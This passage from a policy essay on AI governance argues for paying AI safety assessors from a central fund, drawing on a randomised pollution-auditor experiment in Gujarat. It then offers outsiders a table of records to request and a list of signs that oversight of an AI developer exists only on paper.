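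There is good experimental evidence for changing how auditors are paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of 473 factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. AI safety is also harder to measure than factory pollution, which makes repeat checks more difficult but gives an auditor who favours the developer more room to be lenient.

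Congress could easily copy the payment system. Each large developer would pay into a fund, and an agency would assign it a qualified assessor for a fixed term. So few firms are qualified that a true lottery might be impossible at first, but even rotating assignments among a short list of firms would stop a developer from dismissing an assessor over unfavorable findings.

### Judging an arrangement from outside

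A journalist, legislator or campaigner can start by requesting documents from agencies. Some will be secret, but the reason an agency gives for refusing is also useful. A refusal under the trade-secret exemption, for example, at least confirms that a record exists.

| Document | Whom to ask | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The signed agreement, amendments and side letters | The agency, through a records request | Duties with dates, the legal basis, and who can end it |
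| Records of access, tests, repairs and payments | The agency, the GAO, congressional committees | Whether each side did what it promised |
| Ethics waivers and recusals | The agency's ethics office and the Office of Government Ethics | Officials with a stake in the company or its rivals |
| Audit scope, fees and summary | The company and its auditor | Who chose the auditor, and what the audit left out |
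| Incident reports and summaries | State officials in California and, from 2027, New York | Events that neither party announced |

The next step is to ask both parties the same questions separately. For a testing agreement, one might ask whether the testers have ever found a problem that delayed a release and, if so, who decided on the delay and on what date. Any differences between the answers show what to investigate further. Rival companies and customers can describe how the arrangement has hurt them, and former staff can often explain how it worked in practice. Committee staff can say whether they have read the full text of the agreement, even if they cannot discuss it.

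Several signs suggest that the oversight exists only on paper:

- The overseer has reviewed dozens of models and cannot name one that it delayed, restricted or sent back. The developers may simply have been careful, so it is worth asking about the closest call.
- Only the two parties receive the reports.
- The overseer can lose its budget, contract or access if either party dislikes a finding.
- The deadline keeps running when the reviewers lack staff or a working model.
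- The only penalty is so severe that nobody would use it.
- Nobody can say which official would make the decision if a test went badly.

An outsider can check whether the agency and the company have agreed on who would stop a dangerous model by phoning each and asking for the name. If they give different names, or no name, they have not agreed.
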